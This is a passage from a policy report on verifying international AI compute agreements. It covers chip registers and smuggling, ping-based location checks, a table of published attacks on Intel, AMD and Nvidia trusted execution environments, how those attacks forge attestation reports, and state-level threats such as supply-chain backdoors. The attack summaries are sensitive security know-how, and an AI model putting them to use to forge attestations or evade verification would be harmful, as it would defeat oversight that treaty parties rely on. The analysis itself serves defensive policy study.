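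Chips also contain performance counters, which record how much work of various kinds the chip has done. These could reveal undeclared use, but the CounterSEVeillance attack showed that they can also leak secrets from the protected program. Power meters and network taps outside the chip could provide further evidence. According to Gloria Z, complete accounting has no settled design, even for a data centre whose location is known.

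### Chips that never report

The preceding calculation assumes that the verifier knows how many chips there are. If a declared chip stops sending reports, the verifier can spot this by comparing the reports with the register, and can ask what happened to the chip. But a chip that was never registered leaves no gap in the reports. Remote attestation cannot find such a chip, however good the hardware is, because it only works on chips whose owners let them send reports.

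The trade in smuggled chips gives some idea of how many chips a register could miss. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows what share of the trade investigators have detected. But if 1% of that number, 4,500 chips, worked together at the speed in Gloria Z's example, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three days.

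A register could start from sales records, but the manufacturer may not know where its chips went, because they often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. On 3 December 2026, US senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling allegations. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Huang could not or would not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. McGuire thinks investigators will have to work through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres.

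### Location verification

The United States is considering a partial solution to the problem of chips that go missing after their sale. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses it in detail. The assessment concerns American export controls, under which the government wants to know whether a chip sold legally to one country has ended up in another, but a treaty could use some of the same methods.

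The researchers compared physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation, asking whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner, who interviewed one of the researchers, reports that only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET recommends a central system of pings, with inspectors following up on suspicious results.

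Ping-based verification measures how long a signal takes to travel from a chip to a trusted server and back. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away by fibre. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The chip also needs a secret key to sign its reply so that the server can identify it, which means location verification relies on some of the same hardware as attestation.

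Signals on real networks take indirect routes and meet extra delays. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city. CSET expects the method to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers. For a treaty, some of those servers would probably have to be on the prover's territory, close to the chips, and the verifier would need a way to protect them.

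The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would put this into American law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips that go abroad, and the mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Pings are one of about four options, and "periodic on-site audits" are another. Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an audit they expect. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the department could also choose inventory monitoring. However, CSET found inventory software insufficiently secure.

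The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

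On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. Congress had not passed the package by 5 December, but McGuire expected it to before the end of the year.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would contractually require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect.

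These measures would cover only part of what a treaty needs. The Chip Security Act applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it does not cover American chips in American data centres or the chips that Huawei makes and uses in China. In the reference case, those chips would make up a large part of what each side wanted to count. A state could also forbid companies on its territory from running Nvidia's software.

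When location verification works, it shows that a chip with a particular key was within a certain distance of a server at a certain moment. This would help a treaty's inspectors keep the register up to date and decide which site to ask about when a chip stops responding, but it would not tell them what the chip was doing. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* accordingly treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its use as separate things to verify.

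## Published breaks of trusted execution environments, 2018 to 2026

A TEE protects software only if the hardware works as its makers describe, and since 2018 academic researchers have repeatedly shown that it does not. They usually buy the product, find a weakness, report it privately to the manufacturer, and allow several months for a response before publishing a paper, which often gives the attack a name.

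Two early attacks broke SGX, Intel's TEE for single applications. In August 2018 Jo Van Bulck and colleagues announced Foreshadow, which let software on the same machine read SGX's secrets, including the key used to sign its attestations. In December 2019 Kit Murdock and colleagues announced Plundervolt, which let whoever controlled the operating system cause errors in a protected application's calculations. Those errors could reveal the application's keys. Intel issued updates for both. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP.

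A few groups account for most of the recent work. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham in September 2025, and some of the same researchers followed it a year later with an attack on newer machines, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University produced WireTap and TEE.fail. At ETH Zurich, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde began a series of attacks on AMD processors with *FABRICKED* (2026). The series continued with *BreakFAST*, *Staleus* and *Mior* (all XCA, 2026). XCA is the researchers' name for this family of attacks and for the website where they publish them.

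In the table, "software" means the attacker controls the hypervisor or operating system, and in some cases the firmware that starts the server, but does not open the machine. "Physical" means the attacker also attaches equipment to the connection between processor and memory.

| Break | Authors | Product | Access | Published cost | Guarantee lost | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, Aug 2018 | Van Bulck and colleagues | Intel SGX | Software | No equipment | Secrecy, attestation | Updates, then changes to new chips |
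| Plundervolt, Dec 2019 | Murdock and colleagues | Intel SGX | Software | No equipment | Correct calculation, secrecy | Update |
| Battering RAM, Sept 2025 | De Meulemeester and colleagues | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, brief | Under €50 | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Out of scope |
| WireTap, Oct 2025 | Georgia Tech and Purdue team | Intel SGX | Physical | Under $1,000 | Secrecy, attestation | Out of scope |
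| TEE.fail, Oct 2025 | Chuang and colleagues | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, brief | Under $1,000 | Secrecy, attestation (also for Nvidia GPUs) | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Fabricked, Apr 2026 | Schlüter and colleagues | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | No equipment | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Firmware fixes |
| BreakFAST, May 2026 | Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | No equipment | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | In scope, advisory issued |
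| Staleus, June 2026 | Schlüter and Shinde | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | No equipment | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | In scope, advisory issued |
| DDRop, Sept 2026 | De Meulemeester and colleagues | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, brief | $159 | Integrity; on TDX also secrecy and attestation | Intel and AMD had advance notice |
| Mior, Nov 2026 | ETH Zurich team | AMD SEV-SNP | Software, plus an attached device | Not given | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Fixes from August, more due in December |
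| Skyfall, Nov 2026 | ETH Zurich and Google team | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | No equipment | Secrecy | Fixes from August, more due in November |

### Leaked secrets and false attestations

In the reference case, a break that exposes secrets does limited damage, because the prover already knows its own models and the secrets at risk on its server are mainly the verifier's, such as test questions. A break that allows false attestation is much worse, because the prover could run a forbidden training program while the verifier received a valid report about the agreed one.

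Skyfall is one of the milder breaks. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a confidential virtual machine they had set up as a test. Nothing in the report suggests that they could forge an attestation.

The distinction is not always clear, because the attestation key is itself a secret. Foreshadow, WireTap and TEE.fail all began as ways to read protected data, and in each case that data included a key that an attacker could use to sign false attestations. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how the WireTap team extracted such a key from an Intel server. The server had fully trusted status at the time, according to The Hacker News (2025).

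An attacker can also obtain a false report without learning the key. In Mior, the ETH Zurich team gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and AMD's security processor then signed a report describing the harmless software. De Meulemeester and colleagues did the same on Intel TDX. Fabricked and BreakFAST also produced forged reports.

A stolen key can be copied to any computer, but its certificate belongs to one processor, so a verifier might notice if a hundred servers all signed as the same chip. If the prover falsifies measurements instead, each server signs as itself and its attestation looks normal, but the prover has to attack every server it wants to misreport.

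Staleus shows that even a correct measurement can become useless. XCA describes how the hypervisor forged protected records about a virtual machine and so could read and change the machine's memory after the machine had passed attestation.

At least nine of the eleven breaks therefore undermined attestation; the exceptions are Plundervolt and Skyfall. Intel offers two levels of memory protection for TDX, and DDRop affects them differently. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated reading a victim's memory only at the default level, but could falsify the measurement of their own virtual machine at both levels. The stronger level therefore does little for a treaty verifier worried about false reports, although it helps a cloud customer worried about spying.

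### TEE.fail and Nvidia's GPUs

TEE.fail came closest to breaking the whole chain of evidence from the declared server. In their *Poster* on the attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe extracting an attestation key from Intel machines whose status was "UpToDate". Intel assigns this status to processors that have all current security updates, and a careful verifier would require it. The researchers believe nobody had extracted such a key from a TDX system in that state before. With the key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked on a machine without TEE protection.

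The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000, and they say hobbyists could assemble it from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of observing a server's memory traffic at around $170,000. According to an account quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the operating system.

The attack extended to Nvidia's GPUs because their confidential mode relies on the host processor, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the host's report, they presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they did not need to extract a key from a GPU. They then ran AI workloads without any TEE protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

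On the declared server, the verifier would see valid signatures from Intel and Nvidia, the expected measurements and the right hash for the weights. The GPU reports would be authentic, but they would no longer describe the GPUs doing the work. Tying each GPU to its host with evidence the host could not forge might prevent this.

The AMD result was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from ordinary encryption software inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, on a processor with AMD's newest defence against this type of leak. The poster does not describe a theft of AMD's own attestation key, and its main evidence of forged attestations concerns Intel systems.

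### Why the encryption has these gaps

Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop all exploit design trade-offs in how servers encrypt their memory. The two main ones are that the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and that the hardware does not check whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

For each block of data, the processor in effect computes

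stored value = E(key, address, data)

where E is the encryption function. If the same data goes to the same address twice, the stored value is identical both times. An observer cannot decrypt it directly but can see that it has recurred, and enough recurrences can reveal what the data must be. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic. The usual remedy is to add a number that changes with every write:

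stored value = E(key, address, version, data)

The same data now looks different each time. The version number can also solve the other problem, which engineers call a lack of freshness. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook that has no dates or page numbers. If somebody stops the owner from writing a new line, the owner later unlocks the notebook, finds the old line and cannot tell that it is out of date. The processor likewise decrypts an old value without an error.

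Version numbers take up space, however, and they have to be somewhere an attacker cannot change them. Suppose the processor protects memory in blocks of 64 bytes and keeps an 8-byte version number for each block. There are far too many numbers to fit inside the processor, so they go into ordinary memory, where an attacker could swap them for old ones. They therefore need version numbers of their own, and those need more, until the last few fit on the processor. As a share of the protected memory, all these numbers take up

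1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

For 512 megabytes of protected memory, that is about 73 megabytes in eight layers, and for a terabyte, it is about 146 gigabytes in twelve layers. A single read could require a check in every layer, although the processor can save time by caching recently used numbers. Real designs differ in detail, but the original SGX for personal computers used this kind of scheme.

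Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave up these stronger protections to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The larger size is nearly essential for AI, since a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, about 400 times what the older design could protect. Chuang and colleagues think further research could find encryption that scales without losing these protections.

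Software can partly compensate for the weakness by mixing random values into data before the processor encrypts it, which makes repetition rarer. This would probably be expensive, according to The Hacker News (2025). It also does not give the processor a general way to recognise old data.

### What the vendors promise

Intel and AMD reply that they never promised to stop attackers who have physical access to the machine. A security product's threat model lists the attackers and methods it is supposed to withstand. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

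AMD plans no mitigation for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) because both attacks are outside its published threat model. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's earlier position on such attacks. Nvidia's response is less clear. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers informed Nvidia in June 2025 and that Nvidia acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement.

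The researchers object that companies sell confidential computing as protection from the people who run the machine, and those people can open the machine. Schneier writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker could get the brief access DDRop requires through data-centre employees, tampering during delivery or government orders. KU Leuven also mentions large-scale government surveillance and says Battering RAM leaves no trace.

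Chuang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a mismatch between how server TEEs are designed and how they are used. The designs rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, but many customers use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let strangers join from any location if their computers pass attestation. The vendors' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly worries about other tenants or a careless administrator. But it does not give a treaty verifier the assurance of physical security it needs, since the prover owns the building and has unlimited time with the machines.

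France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, reached a similar conclusion before TEE.fail became public. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes that vendors also exclude attacks on manufacturers and their supply chains, including attacks by states. ANSSI recommends confidential computing as an additional layer of defence but advises users not to rely on it if they consider the cloud provider hostile, because it has too many known vulnerabilities to protect against an active attacker.

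Vendors also exclude some methods that require no physical access. In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google published TDXRay, which infers secrets from patterns in how a protected program uses memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that careful programming inside the TEE can prevent such leaks. AMD's *TDXRay* classifies the techniques as known and out of scope. If a treaty program handled the verifier's test questions, its programmers would therefore have to prevent these leaks themselves.

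The ETH Zurich attacks are harder for a vendor to dismiss. AMD designed SEV-SNP to resist a malicious hypervisor, and Tom's Hardware notes that AMD also treats the server's start-up firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it. XCA reports that AMD accepted BreakFAST as in scope, and AMD accepted Staleus as well. Both attacks broke protections AMD had promised, and neither required physical access to the server.

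Mior requires control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware and also an attached device, so it is somewhat less convenient for an attacker than the label "software-only" on XCA's website suggests. A state that owns its servers would have little trouble meeting these conditions. The team changed the firmware of its test server and ran the attack on only one processor, an EPYC 9135, where the attack read and wrote protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. The team considers two earlier generations potentially affected.

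### Which breaks a patch can close

Some flaws are in firmware, which the manufacturer can replace. Each attestation report includes the firmware version, so a verifier can require the replacement by rejecting reports that show an older version. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the bulletin on Fabricked, lists the lowest version that contains the fix for each family of server processors. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a comparable process, in which Intel releases updated components and later attestations show whether a machine has them.

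This works well when the fix comes out before the flaw becomes public. AMD released its Fabricked fixes for servers between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the bulletin on 14 April 2026, so owners had four months to update. The timing was worse for Mior. AMD dates one part of the fix to August 2026 but planned to give server manufacturers the platform firmware only in December, about a month after the attack became public. The manufacturers then have to pass it on to their customers.

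A patch also cannot validate the reports a verifier has already collected. The ETH Zurich team told AMD about BreakFAST on 26 September 2025 and published it on 12 May 2026. For those seven and a half months, at least two organisations knew how to obtain false reports from machines that verifiers would have accepted. A treaty body that later learned of the flaw would have to decide how far to trust its earlier reports. It would also need a deadline for installing each fix and a rule for machines that miss the deadline.

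Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop are different because they exploit the processor's encryption circuits. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot update these circuits with microcode, the low-level instructions a manufacturer can change after sale. The researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A proper fix will require new chips, and a state that had just bought 100,000 servers would be reluctant to replace them.

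After TEE.fail, some users started to accept reports only from processors they knew to be in secure places. This helps a customer who trusts a particular cloud company. But in the reference case, every declared processor is in the prover's own buildings, so the verifier would first need an independent way to secure them.

Stolen secrets can also remain useful after a patch. AMD chips, much like the H100, derive their signing key from a root secret and the firmware version, so a thief who stole the old key cannot sign as the updated machine. But a thief who has the root secret can calculate the key for any version. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret from an AMD Milan-generation server processor. Once a chip's root secret has been stolen, its report of up-to-date firmware proves nothing, and another update from AMD cannot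 fix this. The verifier would have to stop accepting that chip's certificate, but it might not know which chips were compromised.

In its August 2026 bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD thanks Shen for reporting flaws that could let an attacker run code on the security processor. The bulletin may concern the same research, although AMD says the attack requires physical access. AMD considers the flaws outside its threat model but released fixes as an extra layer of defence, so a company may be able and willing to fix flaws it calls out of scope.

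Some patches can be bypassed. In BadRAM, from 2024, researchers used equipment worth less than $10 to fake AMD attestation reports. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, and Intel and AMD both added software defences. A year later, Battering RAM got past those defences for less than €50. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for a group of flaws disclosed in July 2025. Mior and Fabricked interfere with the same stage of AMD's start-up process, but they are separate attacks, and the fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior.

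### What a count of flaws can show

The table lists nine breaks between the end of September 2025 and the middle of November 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Publication dates depend on conference schedules and on agreements with vendors, so this rate does not measure how quickly the hardware is failing. For example, researchers reported both BreakFAST and Staleus to AMD in September 2025 but published them in different months of 2026.

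The count also depends on where researchers look. Four of the nine breaks belong to one family of attacks on AMD processors, by overlapping teams at one university. Once a group has worked out how an undocumented part of a chip behaves, it can find the next flaw there more quickly, so AMD's long list may partly reflect this attention. XCA says nobody has fully studied whether comparable weaknesses exist in the corresponding parts of Intel and Arm processors.

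Manufacturers nevertheless use such numbers in their marketing. Intel (2026) says in its platform security report that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential-computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025. The difference could mean that Intel's firmware is safer, that AMD attracted more researchers, or that the companies divide the same problems into different numbers of entries.

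Many flaws never get a name. On 11 August 2026 Intel published a high-severity advisory on several flaws in the TDX firmware that could let attackers gain privileges or obtain information. The advisory came with updates but was not tied to a well-known attack. The table omits BadRAM, CacheWarp and *StackWarp* (2026), another software attack that broke the integrity of AMD's confidential virtual machines. No list of broken chips would include the diverted connections that SC Media reported, because that weakness is in a communication protocol.

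Severity ratings are also a poor guide for a treaty. AMD rated Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, or medium, in its bulletin, although the attack could forge attestations and, according to Tom's Hardware, succeeded every time. The rating is medium partly because the attacker must already have administrative control of the server. That requirement lowers the risk for most customers, but a prover has such control from the start.

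The published cost of DDRop, $159, covers the parts for one device in a batch of ten. It excludes assembly and research, and the skilled work by several universities cost far more. Once that work is public, a second attacker can reuse much of it, so $159 is a better estimate of the cost of copying the attack than of inventing it.

A lack of published flaws is weak evidence that a product is secure. No Chinese processor appears in the table, though a treaty between the United States and China would probably have to rely on some. No entry describes a direct theft of keys from an Nvidia GPU either, but those GPUs are newer than the processors in the table, and their closed software makes them harder to study. Formal certification does not supply the missing evidence. ANSSI noted in October 2025 that the main international scheme, Common Criteria, had no standard for TEEs that run software remotely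 and attest to it.

The Hacker News reported in 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is somewhat reassuring for cloud customers, but a successful forgery is hard to notice, and no state yet has a treaty to evade this way.

The published breaks tell us more about which attacks are possible than about how often attacks succeed. One reliable way to forge an attestation report on a current machine is enough to defeat a verifier who relies on the report alone, however many other attacks have failed. Between October 2025 and November 2026, independent teams found ways to do this on both Intel and AMD processors, some with cheap equipment and some with software only.

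## What a state can do that ordinary attackers cannot

Chip makers designed TEEs mainly to keep out dishonest system administrators. Gloria Z describes the usual adversary in confidential computing as an operator who wants to cut corners for commercial reasons. An employer can fire such a person, and a customer can sue the company. A treaty verifier has to plan for a government that wants to train models in secret and can use its laws, police and intelligence service to do so.

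In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover and the verifier are each a government acting together with all its domestic companies. The verifier may want to steal the prover's weights, code and training data, so the chips in the declared server face a capable attacker on each side of the agreement.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects to calling a chip tamper-proof without saying against whom. Commercial actors mostly attack software, and signed firmware and secure boot can in principle stop them. Well-resourced criminal or private groups can also attack some devices physically. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and study its circuits. They also have time, access to chipmakers, and possibly the keys that certify the chips.

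### Custody of the machines

In a commercial data centre, cameras and locked cages limit what a dishonest employee can do to a server. In the reference case, the guards and the people watching the cameras work for the attacker. Engineers can spend months on one machine without anyone on the site reporting them. If they ruin an unregistered server, they can get another, but ruining a declared one is riskier, at least under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because a broken chip stays on record until inspectors certify its destruction.

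Ansari thinks scale limits these attacks, since altering thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a state. This limit offers less protection against small violations. The 100 hidden GPUs in Gloria Z's example, which could complete a forbidden run in about four months, would fit in 13 eight-GPU servers, few enough for a state laboratory to work on by hand. The larger violations that Baker and colleagues want to catch would involve thousands of chips in hundreds of servers and a much larger staff, any of whom might reveal the violation.

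### Rehearsal on identical equipment

A criminal who breaks into someone else's data centre may get only one attempt. A state can buy the same servers, install the same software and build a private copy of the treaty's monitoring system. Cankaya points out that the state can test attacks on this copy in secret and use only those that have proved reliable.

Reliability matters a great deal to an attacker who must stay hidden. Suppose an attack works on 95% of servers and triggers an alarm on the other 5%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of attacking 13 servers without triggering an alarm is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. If rehearsal raises the success rate to 99.9%, that chance rises to about 99%. Some published attacks on current processors are already very reliable in the laboratory.

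Cankaya notes that even after rehearsing, the attacker would have to get past every layer of defence at the same time, on every attempt, with a method that open testing by outside experts had not found. The copy may also differ from the real installation in ways the attacker doesn't know about, particularly if the verifier built part of the equipment and kept its design private. But a state can buy commercial TEEs on the open market, so it can copy that part of the system exactly.

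### Makers, factories and certifying keys

An ordinary attacker has to find an existing flaw in a chip, but a government may be able to ask for one to be added. Ansari considers this the more serious danger from states, because a change made during design, manufacture or packaging can reach every chip in a production run without the labour of altering them one by one.

Buyers have little hope of finding such a change by inspection. Cankaya cites research on a modification made during manufacture that added no circuits and didn't alter the chip's layout, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, but according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a review that Cankaya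 quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

The power to certify chips is even more useful. Someone who holds it can sign false reports without attacking any hardware, and a firmware update wouldn't stop them because the firmware would have no flaw to fix. A government with enough influence over the chip maker could also make a rival's compliant servers fail their checks, because verifiers ask the maker whether it has revoked a certificate.

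Which of these dangers matters depends on who made the chip and where it is:

| | In an American data centre | In a Chinese data centre |
|---|---|---|
| American chip | China may fear false reports made with the maker's help | China may fear spying, remote shutdown or false accusations |
| Chinese chip | The United States may fear spying, remote shutdown or false accusations | The United States may fear false reports made with the maker's help |

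Somebody could object to each of the four outcomes. Better engineering could make them all less likely, but the two governments would still have to agree on whom to trust about the engineering. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable, and suggests spreading trust by requiring keys from several parties. That would make cheating harder, but it would also give each government a say in whether the other's reports count as valid, which both might dislike.

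Cankaya would go further and stop trying to build advanced processors that both rivals can trust. Cankaya thinks commercial vendors are unlikely to persuade anyone that they can resist foreign governments, let alone their own.

### China's questions about the H20

China has already raised this objection about Nvidia's H20, a less capable AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that about two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what the regulator called "backdoor safety risks" and to submit documents. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to get into a system or control it.

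The regulator said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the statement also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Proposals like the Chip Security Act, meant to help Washington locate exported chips, had therefore become part of Beijing's case against the chips.

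Nvidia denied the accusation and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that any built-in remote control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared such controls to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers found basic flaws in the design, and Nvidia says the government's access undermined users' confidence.

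Nvidia accepts software that customers choose to install and can control, but rejects controls fixed in the hardware. Treaty attestation would need a key that the owner cannot read and a reporting function that the owner cannot falsify, and it might also include location checks, though it would not need a kill switch. A Chinese official worried about the H20 would probably worry about those features too. Nvidia also cannot easily prove its denial, because most of the relevant software is closed and inspecting the chip cannot rule out a hidden function.

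The US government also has doubts about Nvidia. On 22 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government wanted Nvidia to explain who had overseen its compliance with the rules on chip exports to China. Nvidia's board had by then taken direct charge of the matter, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a wider American debate about whether the government is doing enough to keep advanced chips from China. These questions concern sales, not hidden functions, but a treaty that used Nvidia as its root of trust would depend on a company that both governments had publicly questioned within 16 months.

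Ansari expects states that import chips to resist any arrangement that lets a few chip-producing countries disable those chips remotely, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no such power over nuclear plants. China can also respond by making more of its own chips, which would reduce its exposure to American companies but require American verifiers to trust Chinese companies.

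### The unexplained elliptic-curve seeds

Suspicion of a government's role in security technology can last for decades even if nobody finds a flaw. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. An elliptic curve is defined by an equation, and the security of the signature depends partly on the numbers in that equation. The designers derived one of these numbers by hashing a starting value, called a seed. The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the agency did not explain where it had got them.

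Hashing kept the NSA from directly picking the number it wanted, but critics worried that it could have tried a huge number of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness only the NSA knew about. According to the usual, more innocent story, NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas hashed a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the exact words. Solinas died in 2023, and nobody could reproduce the seeds.

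The NSA's record made the suspicion about the NIST curves reasonable. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the agency did put a backdoor in a different standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, notes that the two cases were separate.

In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using the company's AI model Claude, found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote a separate program that confirmed the result. It also allowed a calculation of how much choice the NSA could have had. There are about 63 million seconds in two years. If the agency had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first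 16 suitable curves after it, the number of options would have been

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰

The most specific theory of how the NSA could have planted a weakness would have required about 2⁷⁰ options, roughly a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules out that theory. Nobody knows why the NSA skipped about half of the seeds that seem to have qualified.

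Most specialists had trusted the curves, but Valsorda says the speculation harmed confidence in sound technology. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that such doubt "chips away at trust". Treaty negotiators would have to satisfy politicians and security services as well as specialists, so a doubt that experts consider weak could still block ratification.

The seeds were also an unusually easy case to settle, because they were public and anyone who guessed the method could run it and compare the results. No similar test can show that a chip maker never gave its government a copy of a signing key. The company must keep the key secret for the system to work, and copying the key doesn't change it. A rival that suspected such a copy might never be able to resolve the suspicion.

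### AI makes flaws cheaper to find

Until recently, finding a flaw in a well-studied security design usually took scarce experts a long time. HAWK, a digital signature method, was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist future quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack that halved HAWK's effective key strength. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, the price of three H100s in 2025.

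One researcher, who was not an expert in the branch of mathematics behind HAWK, gave the model occasional guidance, mostly about managing the project. The expected work to recover a key for a small version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems.

HAWK is published mathematics, so the result does not directly measure how well AI can find flaws in closed chip firmware. However, Anthropic says the same model had earlier found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. The chain of evidence from an attested server depends on correct code as well as sound mathematics.

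Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic expects AI review to lead to stronger standards in the long run, and a treaty body could have every component examined before the treaty took effect. But a state that wanted to cheat would keep any flaw it found to itself. In June, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw it had found, and it published the finding in July.

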